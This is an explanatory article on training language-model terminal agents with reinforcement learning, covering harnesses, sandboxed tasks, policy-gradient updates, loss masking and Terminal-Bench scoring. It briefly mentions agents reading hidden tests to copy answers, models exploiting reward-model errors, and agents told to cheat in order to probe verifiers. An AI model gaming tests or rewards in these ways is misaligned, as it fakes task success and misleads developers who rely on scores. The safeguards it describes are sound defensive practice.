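# Reinforcement learning for terminal agents: training language models on long shell and tool tasks

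## How language models act in a terminal and learn from reward

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a task by running shell commands and reading the output. Programmers use such agents to fix bugs, configure servers and analyse data, often through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A model trained only to continue text can usually write a plausible command, but completing a task that takes fifty commands, some of which fail, is harder. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times in a disposable copy of a computer, a program checks what each attempt achieved, and an update to the model makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The leading companies keep their methods mostly secret. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes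 the training data behind the best terminal agents as largely undisclosed. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

### Commands, containers and tokens

A shell is a program that accepts typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. Bash is the most popular one on Unix systems. A typical command is `grep -l "TODO" *.java`. Here `grep` is the utility, a small program that searches text. The flag `-l` changes its behaviour so that it prints only file names, and the arguments `"TODO"` and `*.java` give the pattern and the files to search. A finished command returns some text and an exit code, a number that by convention is zero on success. Many commands also change the machine, for example by creating a file, installing a package or stopping a server, and the next command runs on the changed machine.

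The agent's commands run in a sandbox, usually a container, to keep a half-trained model from altering a real computer. Docker's *What is a container?* defines a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own files, its own view of the system and adjustable limits on memory and processor use. A virtual machine isolates software more strongly but has to boot a complete operating system, while a container shares the host's kernel (the core of the operating system) and starts in about a second. The image, the package of files from which a container starts, matters most for training. An image never changes after it is built, and whatever the agent writes goes into a separate layer that disappears with the container, so a hundred attempts at one task can start from identical files.

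A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the model samples a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. After `ls -`, for instance, it might give `l` a probability of 0.6 and `a` a probability of 0.2, with the remainder spread over thousands of unlikely tokens. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing what comes next is called a policy. The model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, determine the probabilities, and training changes these parameters.

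### How text becomes action

A program called the harness connects the model to the shell. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses the word this way, for the part of Codex that contains the agent loop and the logic for executing commands.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest harness possible. The model writes some reasoning and then one command between a pair of tags. The harness extracts the command, runs it in a shell that stays open for the whole attempt, and appends the output and a note of whether the command succeeded to the conversation. The model generates its next turn from everything so far, including its own earlier reasoning. An attempt ends when the model writes "done" instead of a command or reaches a limit, which was 16 turns or 16,000 tokens during training. Tests that the model has never seen are then run inside the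 container to determine whether the task is complete.

Other harnesses work differently, which affects what a model has to learn. mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness, also offers only Bash, but it runs each command as a separate process, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. Terminus 2, which comes with the widely used set of test tasks Terminal-Bench, has the model send keystrokes to a live terminal session. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, found the keystroke interface brittle with small models and trained on a variant of mini-SWE-agent with a persistent shell.

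The decision problem has the same form under any of these harnesses. In the notation of *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the agent at turn *t* draws an action *a<sub>t</sub>* from its policy, conditioned on the complete history *h<sub>t</sub>* of earlier outputs and actions. The policy needs the whole history because the latest output rarely shows what state the machine is in. For example, an agent can learn that it installed a library twenty turns ago far more easily from the history than by inspecting the machine again.

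### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of two main ways to improve the policy. It starts with recorded rollouts, which are complete attempts at tasks, usually by a stronger "teacher" model, and adjusts the parameters to make each token of the recorded reasoning and commands more probable. SFT can work with little data. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful rollouts, and its success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a test made of real software repairs, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. But someone has to supply the rollouts, and Gandhi and colleagues point out that the teacher's ability limits the student's. The rollouts also show the situations a competent teacher gets into, so a weaker student that makes different mistakes ends up in situations for which it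 has no example.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs a way to score them but no recorded solutions. But the model must already succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. This is one reason developers often run SFT before reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues skipped SFT with recent Qwen models, which Qwen's developers had already trained well enough to start reinforcement learning directly.

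The usual update is a policy gradient. In its simplest form, for one rollout with final reward *R*:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\,\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *θ* stands for the parameters and *π<sub>θ</sub>* for the policy. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action *a<sub>t</sub>* more probable after history *h<sub>t</sub>*. The number in front, called the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline *b*, which is the reward one would have expected anyway. Its size sets how far to move the parameters, and its sign sets whether to move along the gradient or against it. The update therefore makes every action in a rollout more probable if the reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below.

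Suppose the model attempts a task four times, and one attempt passes the tests (reward 1) while three fail (reward 0). If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the commands in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much computing time the attempts took.

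The formula contains no description of the shell. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on *θ*. Trainers can therefore run commands and record the results without modeling how Linux works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the full derivation. It also shows why subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction, so long as the baseline does not depend on the action chosen.

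The training signal is still noisy, because every command in a successful rollout is reinforced equally, including those that achieved nothing or nearly ruined the attempt. Useful commands become distinguishable from useless ones only over many rollouts, since they appear more often in attempts that succeed.

### One answer or many turns

Much of the early success of reinforcement learning on language models came from problems with a single answer. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, for example, and a checker compares the final number with the correct one. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one, in which the prompt is the only state, the whole response is the only action, and the episode then ends. The response may be thousands of tokens long, but nothing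 outside the model changes while the model generates it.

An agent's situation differs in two respects. Its actions change the environment, so a bad command on turn 5 can make a step needed on turn 30 impossible. It also sees only part of the environment at any time. The disk may be full or a configuration file wrong, and the agent won't know until it runs a command that exposes the problem. Zhang and colleagues accordingly model the agent's task as a partially observable decision process in which rewards may arrive at any step. In practice, intermediate steps often have no reward. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, assigns the entire reward to the last token the model generates. The agent then gets as little feedback as a model solving a mathematics problem, but makes far more decisions.

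Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, tested whether methods for single answers also work over many turns. They tried two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, in four small environments, with models of 0.5 billion parameters in three of them and 3 billion in the fourth. On a gambling task and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, performance rose at first and then collapsed, and the models' reasoning, varied in early rollouts, shrank to a few stock phrases. In a simulated web shop, both algorithms kept improving. Wang and colleagues conclude that single-turn methods may not transfer directly to agents. This warning is probably right, but the gambling task has only one turn, so the number of turns cannot fully explain the collapse. The models were also very small. Gandhi and colleagues later ran plain PPO on terminal tasks of up to 16 turns, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters,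 and saw the reward rise throughout training.

### What the terminal offers and what it costs

Terminal tasks suit reinforcement learning partly because commands actually execute, so a test can check whether a program compiles or an output file holds the right numbers. Training a chatbot on human preferences typically relies on a second model that predicts which answers people would like, and the chatbot can learn to exploit that model's errors. Tests have errors too, but a developer can read a test and fix it. Terminal tasks also cover many kinds of work. The 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench include scientific computing, security, system administration and training machine-learning models, and an agent can approach all of them through the same text interface. To add a new kind of task, a developer needs a new container and new tests but can keep the same harness.

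The difficulties come from the length of the tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on attempts that could exceed 300 turns. One batch of rollouts used hundreds of sandbox-hours, and with a pass-or-fail reward each rollout gave only one bit of information. Their first training campaign with such a reward never improved on the starting model. Gandhi and colleagues also used a pass-or-fail reward, and one of their 7-billion-parameter models went from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks of the same type. The two projects differ in much besides task length, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it is consistent with how the update is calculated. Gandhi and colleagues' tasks are short and fairly easy, so a group of attempts at one task will often contain both successes and failures, which makes a sparse reward informative enough.

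Even a modest project needs many attempts. Ivison and colleagues' standard run has 500 updates, each on 8 tasks with 32 attempts per task, or 128,000 attempts in total, not counting those they discard. They estimate that renting the sandboxes for one run of their 9-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,150. That excludes the cost of the graphics processors that generate the text and compute the updates.

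### From single commands to open training recipes

The oldest relevant work treated using the shell as a matter of translating English into Bash. For *NL2Bash*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) hired freelancers to collect Bash commands from the web, each with a one-sentence English description, and kept 9,305 pairs. They included only one-line commands and excluded loops, variables and redirection of output, since their meaning depends on context. Their best system produced a correct full command for 36% of the test descriptions. People had to judge correctness, because many different commands do the same thing. Lin and colleagues noted that one could instead run two commands in a virtual environment and compare the outcomes, but left this to future work. Researchers took up the idea within a few years. *TerminalWorld* (2026) lists InterCode, from 2023, as an early benchmark that executed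 commands and returned feedback.

Software repair then supplied the first large collections of executable training tasks. SWE-Bench had a training set of 19,000 repairs from GitHub, but no working environments to run them in. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, which had 2,438 runnable Python tasks with tests. Getting the software dependencies right took about 200 hours of human work. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reached more than 8,100 tasks by starting from recorded code changes and having a language model write the problem descriptions. Models trained on equal numbers of rollouts from real and synthetic descriptions scored almost the same, 28.0% and 27.8%, an early sign that machine-written tasks could be good enough. Both projects trained their agents by imitating successful rollouts, although "gym" is a term from reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues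 also tried having a model learn from its own successes, which helped in one harness but not in another.

Terminal-Bench shifted attention from code repair to general terminal work, but its hand-made tasks were meant for testing and were far too few to train on. Open recipes for reinforcement learning on broad terminal tasks followed in 2026. Endless Terminals appeared in January with 3,255 tasks generated by a pipeline without human annotators, and TMax appeared in June with 13,565 tasks. In September, T1 applied reinforcement learning to a 122-billion-parameter model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raising its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%.

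## What a terminal task contains and how an attempt runs

T1's training set has 15,000 tasks. A program has to start, run and check each one without human help, so the tasks need a standard format. Several projects use the layout that Terminal-Bench introduced and Harbor, a framework for running agents in sandboxes, later revised. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, a task is a folder with an instruction, a configuration file, a sandbox definition, tests and, optionally, a reference solution.

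### The parts of a task

In an invented example, the task concerns a login server under attack, and the instruction is a plain text file with two parts. First, the agent should find the address that caused most of the past month's failed logins and write it and its number of failures to `/workdir/report.json`, under the keys `address` and `count`. Second, it should install a script at `/usr/local/bin/rotate-logs` that moves the contents of `/srv/logs/auth.log` into a new compressed archive in the same folder. The server must keep logging to `auth.log` afterwards.

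The instruction gives exact paths and key names because the tests check for them and the agent has no other way to learn them. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose tests enforced requirements missing from the instruction, since an agent could do sensible work on such a task and still lose reward.

The sandbox definition is usually a Dockerfile, a list of steps for building a container image. Here it installs the login server and copies in the starting files, which are the current log and four compressed archives of older entries. The starting files in some of Ivison and colleagues' tasks include images, audio recordings or compiled programs, which a text-only model has to examine with command-line tools. The configuration file can also contain a health check, a command that Harbor repeats until it succeeds. In this task it would confirm that the server is running before the agent's first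 turn.

The configuration file also sets resource and time limits. Harbor's sample file allows one processor core, 2 GB of memory, 10 GB of disk, and two minutes each for the agent and the verifier. In practice, time limits vary widely. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent ten minutes per training task, while *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 long test tasks, allowed 90 minutes. Under a time limit, a slower sandbox makes a task harder. Ivison and colleagues had fewer timeouts with a commercial sandbox provider than on their own machines, because software often installed faster in the provider's sandboxes.

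The verifier is a script that runs the tests and writes a number to a reward file. This task has five tests, close to the median of four in T1's training set, where the largest verifiers have about 35. The tests must stay out of the image, because an agent that could read them could copy the expected answer. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* reports that developers using Terminal-Bench's original layout sometimes put the tests into the image by accident. Harbor keeps the tests in a separate folder from the image's files and handles copying them into the container. Since May 2026, Harbor (2026) has also let developers run the verifier in a second sandbox, which receives only the files the task lists. This separates the agent from the tests more strictly, but the fifth test here would not work because it needs the running server.

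The reference solution is a script that completes the task, and the agent never sees it. Harbor can run this script in place of an agent to check whether the task is solvable and whether the tests accept a correct solution.

### One attempt, turn by turn

Suppose the harness keeps one shell open and runs one command per turn. It starts the container and gives the model a prompt with the instruction and the required format for commands. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, saying it should look at the log's format first, and then the command `tail -n 3 /srv/logs/auth.log`. The harness runs the command and appends the last three lines of the log to the conversation. On turn 2, the agent counts the failed logins from each address in `auth.log`. The address 203.0.113.7 has the most, at 212, and on turn 3 the agent writes that to the report.

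The report is wrong, but nothing so far has shown it. On turn 4 the agent starts on the second half of the instruction, lists the folder with `ls -l /srv/logs`, and finds the four archives. The current log covers only the last six days, so on turn 5 the agent repeats the count with `zgrep`, which also searches compressed files. Now 198.51.100.23 leads with 1,904 failures, and on turn 6 the agent corrects the report.

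On turn 7 the agent writes a rotation script that compresses `auth.log` under a time-stamped name, deletes the original and creates an empty `auth.log`. On turn 8 it runs the script, which finishes with exit code zero and leaves a new archive in the folder. The agent could stop here, but on turn 9 it tries to log in with a wrong password and then checks `auth.log`, which is still empty. A Unix program keeps writing to a file it has opened even after another program deletes that file, so the server is still logging to the deleted original. On turn 10 the agent adds a line to the script that signals the server to reopen its log. On turn 11 it runs the script again, repeats the failed login and finds it recorded in `auth.log`. On turn 12 it declares the task complete, the harness ends the conversation, and the verifier runs.

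The verifier runs only once, but the table gives the result it would have returned at four points in the attempt.

| Test | After turn 3 | After turn 6 | After turn 8 | After turn 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report is valid and has both keys | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Address is correct | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Count is correct | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Script moves every log line into an archive | fail | fail | pass | pass |
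| New logins still reach `auth.log` | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Tests passed | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

An agent that stops after turn 6, perhaps because it has lost track of the second request, passes three of five tests. The usual test script writes 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so this agent would get the same reward as one that did nothing, although a dense reward would give it some credit. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* found that a model trained to imitate only the first 4,000 tokens of each recorded attempt tended to stop early. A version that had imitated 12,000 tokens succeeded in 111 attempts, and in 82 of those it first ran into a failure, diagnosed it and recovered.

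### Hidden state and partial observation

The agent needed the deliberate failed login on turn 9 because no earlier output could have told it which file the server was writing to. In formal terms the task is a partially observable Markov decision process. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, which comes down to three rules:

$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim \Omega(\cdot\mid s_{t+1}),\qquad a_t\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

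The state *s<sub>t</sub>* is the condition of the whole sandbox, including its files, running processes and open connections. The rule *P* describes how the action *a<sub>t</sub>* changes the machine. The observation *o<sub>t+1</sub>* is the text that comes back. Because this text depends on the command as well as on the machine, the state must include the terminal's latest output to fit the definition. The policy *π<sub>θ</sub>* cannot see *s<sub>t</sub>*, so it chooses each action based on the history *h<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*), where *o*<sub>0</sub> is the prompt. When the attempt ends in state *s<sub>T</sub>*, the verifier computes a reward *R*(*s<sub>T</sub>*), and all earlier rewards are zero. The general definition also includes a discount factor for later rewards, which Yang and colleagues set to one, so success after 300 turns counts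 as much as success after ten.

Shrivastava and colleagues call terminal output a "lossy textual projection of the container state". After turn 8, for example, the agent had seen an exit code of zero and a new archive. The machine would have produced the same output whether or not its logging worked, and the agent could find out only by taking another action. Ideally, an agent would maintain a belief, a probability for each possible state given the history, and use it to choose its next command. Doing this exactly would take far too much computation, so the model works directly from the text of the history. It has to learn from reward that some commands are worth running only for what they reveal.

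A developer can also improve the agent's first view of the machine. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) used a harness that selected files that looked relevant and put them in the prompt before the first command. On file-editing and data-lookup tasks, scores rose on seven of nine measures, by at most 3.8 percentage points, and fell slightly on the other two. Their agents had only six steps per task, so seeing relevant files at the start mattered more than it would over a hundred turns.

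### Which tokens the update uses

The model generates each action one token at a time. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore obtains the probability of a whole action by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the history and the tokens already written in that action. The stored rollout is one long sequence in which these tokens alternate with text from the terminal. The trainer attaches a mask to it, a list with a one for every token the model generated and a zero for every other token. Part of the login attempt would look like this:

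| Part of the stored rollout | Where the tokens came from | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the instruction | harness and task | 0 |
| Reasoning and `ls -l /srv/logs` | model | 1 |
| List of five files | terminal | 0 |
| Reasoning and the `zgrep` command | model | 1 |
| Addresses with their counts | terminal | 0 |

With *x<sub>j</sub>* for the token at position *j*, *m<sub>j</sub>* for its mask value and *A* for the rollout's advantage, the simplest form of the loss is:

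$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-A\sum_j m_j\,\log\pi_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

A token with mask zero adds nothing to the sum but still serves as context. The trainer computes the probability of the `zgrep` command given the list of files, so the update can make the model more likely to search archives when it sees them. In T1's longer attempts, about 10,000 tokens per rollout count toward the loss.

Without the mask, the update would train the model on the terminal's output as if the model had written it. In a failed attempt, for example, the advantage is negative, so the update would make the model assign a lower probability to the true output of its commands. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the gradient when the mask is missing and the environment prints something unexpected. It builds the mask during the rollout, while the source of every token is still known, and stores it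 with the tokens. Mistakes in the mask are easy to make and produce no error message, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends having the training program stop unless the mask is as long as the token sequence, contains only 0s and 1s, and includes at least one 1.

Terminal output can still be a useful training target when the loss does not depend on the reward. Shrivastava and colleagues added a second loss that trains the model to predict what its commands will print, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It needs no extra rollouts, since the trainer has already computed the probabilities. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 2.7% of attempts when trained with the ordinary masked loss and 5.2% when trained with both losses. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 5.2% to 10.8%. These gains are based on few successes (12 against 23 out of 445 attempts for the smaller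 model), and a third model, which had first imitated expert rollouts, barely improved. On 100 held-out tasks like those in training, however, all three gained between 5 and 10 points. The second loss needs a small weight. At four times the chosen weight, training could collapse, leaving the model issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) applies the same idea in the imitation stage before reinforcement learning. Models that learned to predict terminal output in that stage went on to vary the later parts of their commands more than other models did. Those parts usually contain the flags and file paths. The first few tokens varied about as much as in other models.

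### Keystrokes or commands

In the login attempt, the harness passes complete commands to a shell. Terminus-2 instead gives the model a live screen through tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open in the background. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2* documentation, the model sends keystrokes, so it can scroll, move through menus with the arrow keys or start a second shell. It can also use interactive programs such as text editors. But the model has to press Enter itself and judge from the screen whether a program has finished.

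mini-SWE-agent starts a new process for each command, so developers can easily swap one kind of sandbox for another, but the model can't use an editor that waits for keystrokes. The project's description, *Nano SWE Agent*, also stresses that the harness only adds to the end of the history. The stored rollout is therefore exactly what the model read, and one mask covers it. Terminus-2 by default replaces part of a long history with a summary, so its rollouts can break into several sequences.

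The choice of harness changes scores considerably. Ivison and colleagues ran an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of terminal tasks, with several harnesses. It solved 49.4% of the tasks with their persistent shell, 44.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 37.9% with Terminus-2. They attribute the lower Terminus-2 score to its more complicated output format, though the harnesses also differ in their prompts. For a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2 was about five points, which is within measurement noise.

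Reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary use of an agent, requires the exact tokens and their probabilities from the model being updated. The trainer therefore has to generate every turn itself and send only the commands to the sandbox. Products such as Claude Code normally run as finished programs that call a model themselves. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* does not support running such programs inside the container, because they leave only a transcript.

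### What makes a task long

A task is long when its steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as the correct count in the login task depended on finding the archives. A lot of work does not by itself make a task long, since a single command with a loop can measure a thousand files.

Some steps also cannot be undone. If the agent had begun with the rotation script and named the new archive `auth.log.1.gz`, running the script would have overwritten an existing archive that held part of the evidence for the report. No later command could have restored the correct count. Other mistakes stay hidden for a while. The faulty script from turn 7 ran without an error on turn 8 and did visible damage only when someone tried to log in. In a larger task, dozens of turns can separate a mistake from its first symptom, and the agent then has to work out which of its many changes caused it.

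Slow programs add more to an attempt's running time than to its number of turns. Compiling a large project, for example, may take twenty minutes but only one command. Ivison and colleagues stop any command that runs longer than 120 seconds, so their agents would have to run such a job in the background and check on it later.

The averages below come from Ivison and colleagues, who ran Gemini 3 Flash on samples of several training sets, and Li and colleagues, who ran 17 leading models. SWE-Smith is a collection of software-repair tasks.

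| Tasks | Mean turns per attempt | Mean tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 15.7 | 117,000 |
| TMax | 31.5 | 446,000 |
| SWE-Smith | 41.2 | 582,000 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 239 | 9.8 million |

The token counts are high because they are sums over turns, and the model reprocesses the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds *c* tokens, *n* turns total about *cn*²/2 tokens, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. The TMax figures are consistent with roughly 900 new tokens per turn and a final history of under 30,000 tokens.

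The number of turns depends on the agent as well as the task. On the same 46 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 302 turns, while GPT-5.5 averaged 208 and solved more tasks. An agent that repeats a failing command can spend a hundred turns on a short-horizon task. Most open training runs never reach these lengths. Ivison and colleagues end an attempt after 64 tool calls or 65,536 tokens, and Shrivastava and colleagues end one after 16 turns.

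## How terminal agents are tested and how far scores can be trusted

Most claims about training terminal agents rest on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents). Stanford University and the Laude Institute led its first release in May 2025, and its developers have revised it several times since. An agent's score is the percentage of its attempts that pass the task's tests. The same model's score can vary by ten percentage points depending on who runs the benchmark and how, and many published improvements are smaller than that.

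### Terminal-Bench and its revisions

Version 2.0 of the benchmark in *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) has 89 tasks based on problems from real work, each with a human-written solution. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited these tasks with automated checks and a language model as judge, and found faults in 28.

The Terminal-Bench team released the repaired set as version 2.1 in May 2026. Nine tasks had relied on something on the internet that later changed. Eight had allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In other tasks, the instruction and the tests didn't match. For example, one instruction specified a PostgreSQL database query while the tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different system, so an agent could fail by following the instruction. The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, but Buchanan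 and colleagues found that the order of 19 agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Version 2.0 therefore understated what agents could do but ranked them fairly well, and its scores are not comparable with those from version 2.1.

By mid-2026 the best agents solved more than 80% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which made it hard to tell them apart. In July, version 3.0 replaced all the tasks with 74 harder ones, whose outputs include formal proofs, circuit designs and musical scores. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 78.9% of version 2.1 but only 21.1% of 3.0. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench.

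The checks on new tasks are also stricter. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, describes an automated review against 35 criteria, including whether a reader could derive the tests from the instruction alone. The reference solution must score 1, and doing nothing must score 0. Reviewers read leading agents' attempts to confirm that failures come from a lack of ability, not a broken environment. Agents explicitly told to cheat also try to get past the verifier.

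Version 4.0 followed in August. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two with public solutions. It repaired 19 of the remaining 66 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Version 4.1, which is already out, has the same tasks with updated verifiers. The project changes the first number when testers must run their agents again, and the second when they only need to regrade saved results.

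### Other test sets

Small models solve so few Terminal-Bench tasks that their developers often use the easier Terminal-Bench Lite, from the OpenThoughts-Agent team. Before Ivison and colleagues trained it, their 9-billion-parameter model solved about half of Lite but only 20.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Alibaba's Terminal-Bench Pro is larger and was designed with more attention to keeping test tasks out of training data.

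Li and colleagues' Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives partial credit because a pass-or-fail score would hide most of what an agent achieves over hundreds of turns. Yang and colleagues report that T1 scores 27.9%, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Two different task sets are called Terminal-Bench Hard, so scores on them are not comparable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes one, on which GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 65.9%. Yang and colleagues report 38.0% for T1 on the other, a 100-task set for which they cite another paper. That paper also introduced the method that generated T1's training tasks, so the 38.0% may be weaker evidence of how T1 handles unfamiliar tasks than its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

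Terminal-Bench-Science covers research work such as fitting models, reconstructing images and proving theorems. Scientists submitted 920 proposals, and 70 became tasks after reviews of their scientific validity, technical construction and difficulty. At launch, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page that also tracks related benchmarks, later listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%.

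### Scores in late 2026

The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, as of late November, with an October leaderboard from Snorkel AI. Snorkel AI's margins reflect variation between runs.

| Model | Weights | Score on version 4.0 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | public | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | 65.2% | Artificial Analysis |
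| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 64.8% ± 3.1 | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 64.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 58.2% ± 2.8 | Snorkel AI |
| GLM-5.3 | public | 41.8% ± 3.2 | Snorkel AI |

The top four scores are within about three points of each other, or two tasks out of 66, which is too close to show which model is best. An open-weight model is level with the closed ones on this test, whereas in the October results the best open model, GLM-5.3, trailed Opus 5.5 by 23 points.

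Open training projects mostly report results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 or 2.1, where the best models now score well above those in the projects' comparison tables. Yang and colleagues compare T1, which scores 64.0% on version 2.1, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1, released the same month as T1, scores 91.4% in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

### One model, several scores

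GPT-5.5 has at least four scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0% and Anthropic measured about 81% with a mini-SWE-agent harness. The official leaderboard lists 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% with Terminus-2.

The harness can decide which of two models looks better. Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 63.8% with Terminus-2 and 70.1% with Claude Code. T1's 64.0% is about the same as the first score and about six points below the second. Using the same harness for every model makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how well each model would work for a user in the product built around it.

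Time limits and hardware also affect scores. Fable 5 solved 33.8% of the tasks in version 3.0 and 44.5% in version 4.0, although 4.0 added no tasks and dropped two easy ones. Longer time limits and repaired tasks probably explain much of the rise, though the runs may also have used different reasoning settings. Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4% between the same two versions, so adding a constant to old scores does not convert them to new ones.

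Ivison and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on version 2.0 with a commercial sandbox provider, where they had fewer timeouts, and 29.6% on version 2.1 on their own machines. Most agents scored higher on 2.1 than on 2.0, so the lower score is surprising. Slower sandboxes are a plausible cause, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A tester also has to decide what to do when a model refuses a task. Fable 5.1 often refuses work related to biology or hacking, so the testing company Vals AI let two other Claude models take over when it did. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score on version 2.1 of 85.0% with this help, or 79.0% if every assisted attempt counts as a failure. The other models stepped in on 23 of 267 attempts, and the difference between the two scores implies that 16 of those succeeded. Artificial Analysis also allowed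 a fallback, but its score of 91.4% is about six points higher than Vals AI's 85.0%.

The gap is even larger on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 at 40.0%, while the software company Vellum reports that Anthropic's own run gave 52.6%. Refusals may contribute to this gap, since 19 of the 70 tasks come from the life sciences.

### Sampling error

Even with an identical setup, a second run would give a somewhat different score. If an agent solves a fraction *p* of *n* tasks in one pass, the usual estimate of the standard error is:

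$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times 0.36}{89}}\approx 0.051$$

A score of 64% on 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 54% to 74%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

Testers usually repeat the benchmark instead, because running old tasks again is easier than writing new ones. This reduces only part of the error. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the agent's chance of solving task *i*. After *k* passes, the squared standard error is approximately:

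$$\mathrm{SE}_k^2\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{k}\right)$$

The variance term represents chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, and the other term represents chance within each attempt. More passes reduce only the second. If the agent had a 64% chance on every task, five passes would cut the error from 5.1 to 2.3 points. If it always solved the same 57 tasks and always failed the other 32, every pass would return 64%, but the uncertainty about how the agent would do on another 89 tasks of the same kind would still be 5 points. Real agents fall between these two cases.

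Published margins often cover only the variation between passes. Ivison and colleagues ran three passes and report 29.6% ± 1.8 on version 2.1. If the roughly 267 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2.8, so their smaller figure probably leaves out the variation from the choice of tasks. Leaving that out is reasonable when comparing two models on the same tasks, since both face the same easy and hard ones. Their model scores 9.1 points higher than the untrained one, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference. Training on the next-best dataset gave 28.8% ± 1.6, and a gap of 0.8 points is too small to show which dataset is better. These margins also exclude the variation between training runs, which one can measure only by retraining the model with a different random seed.

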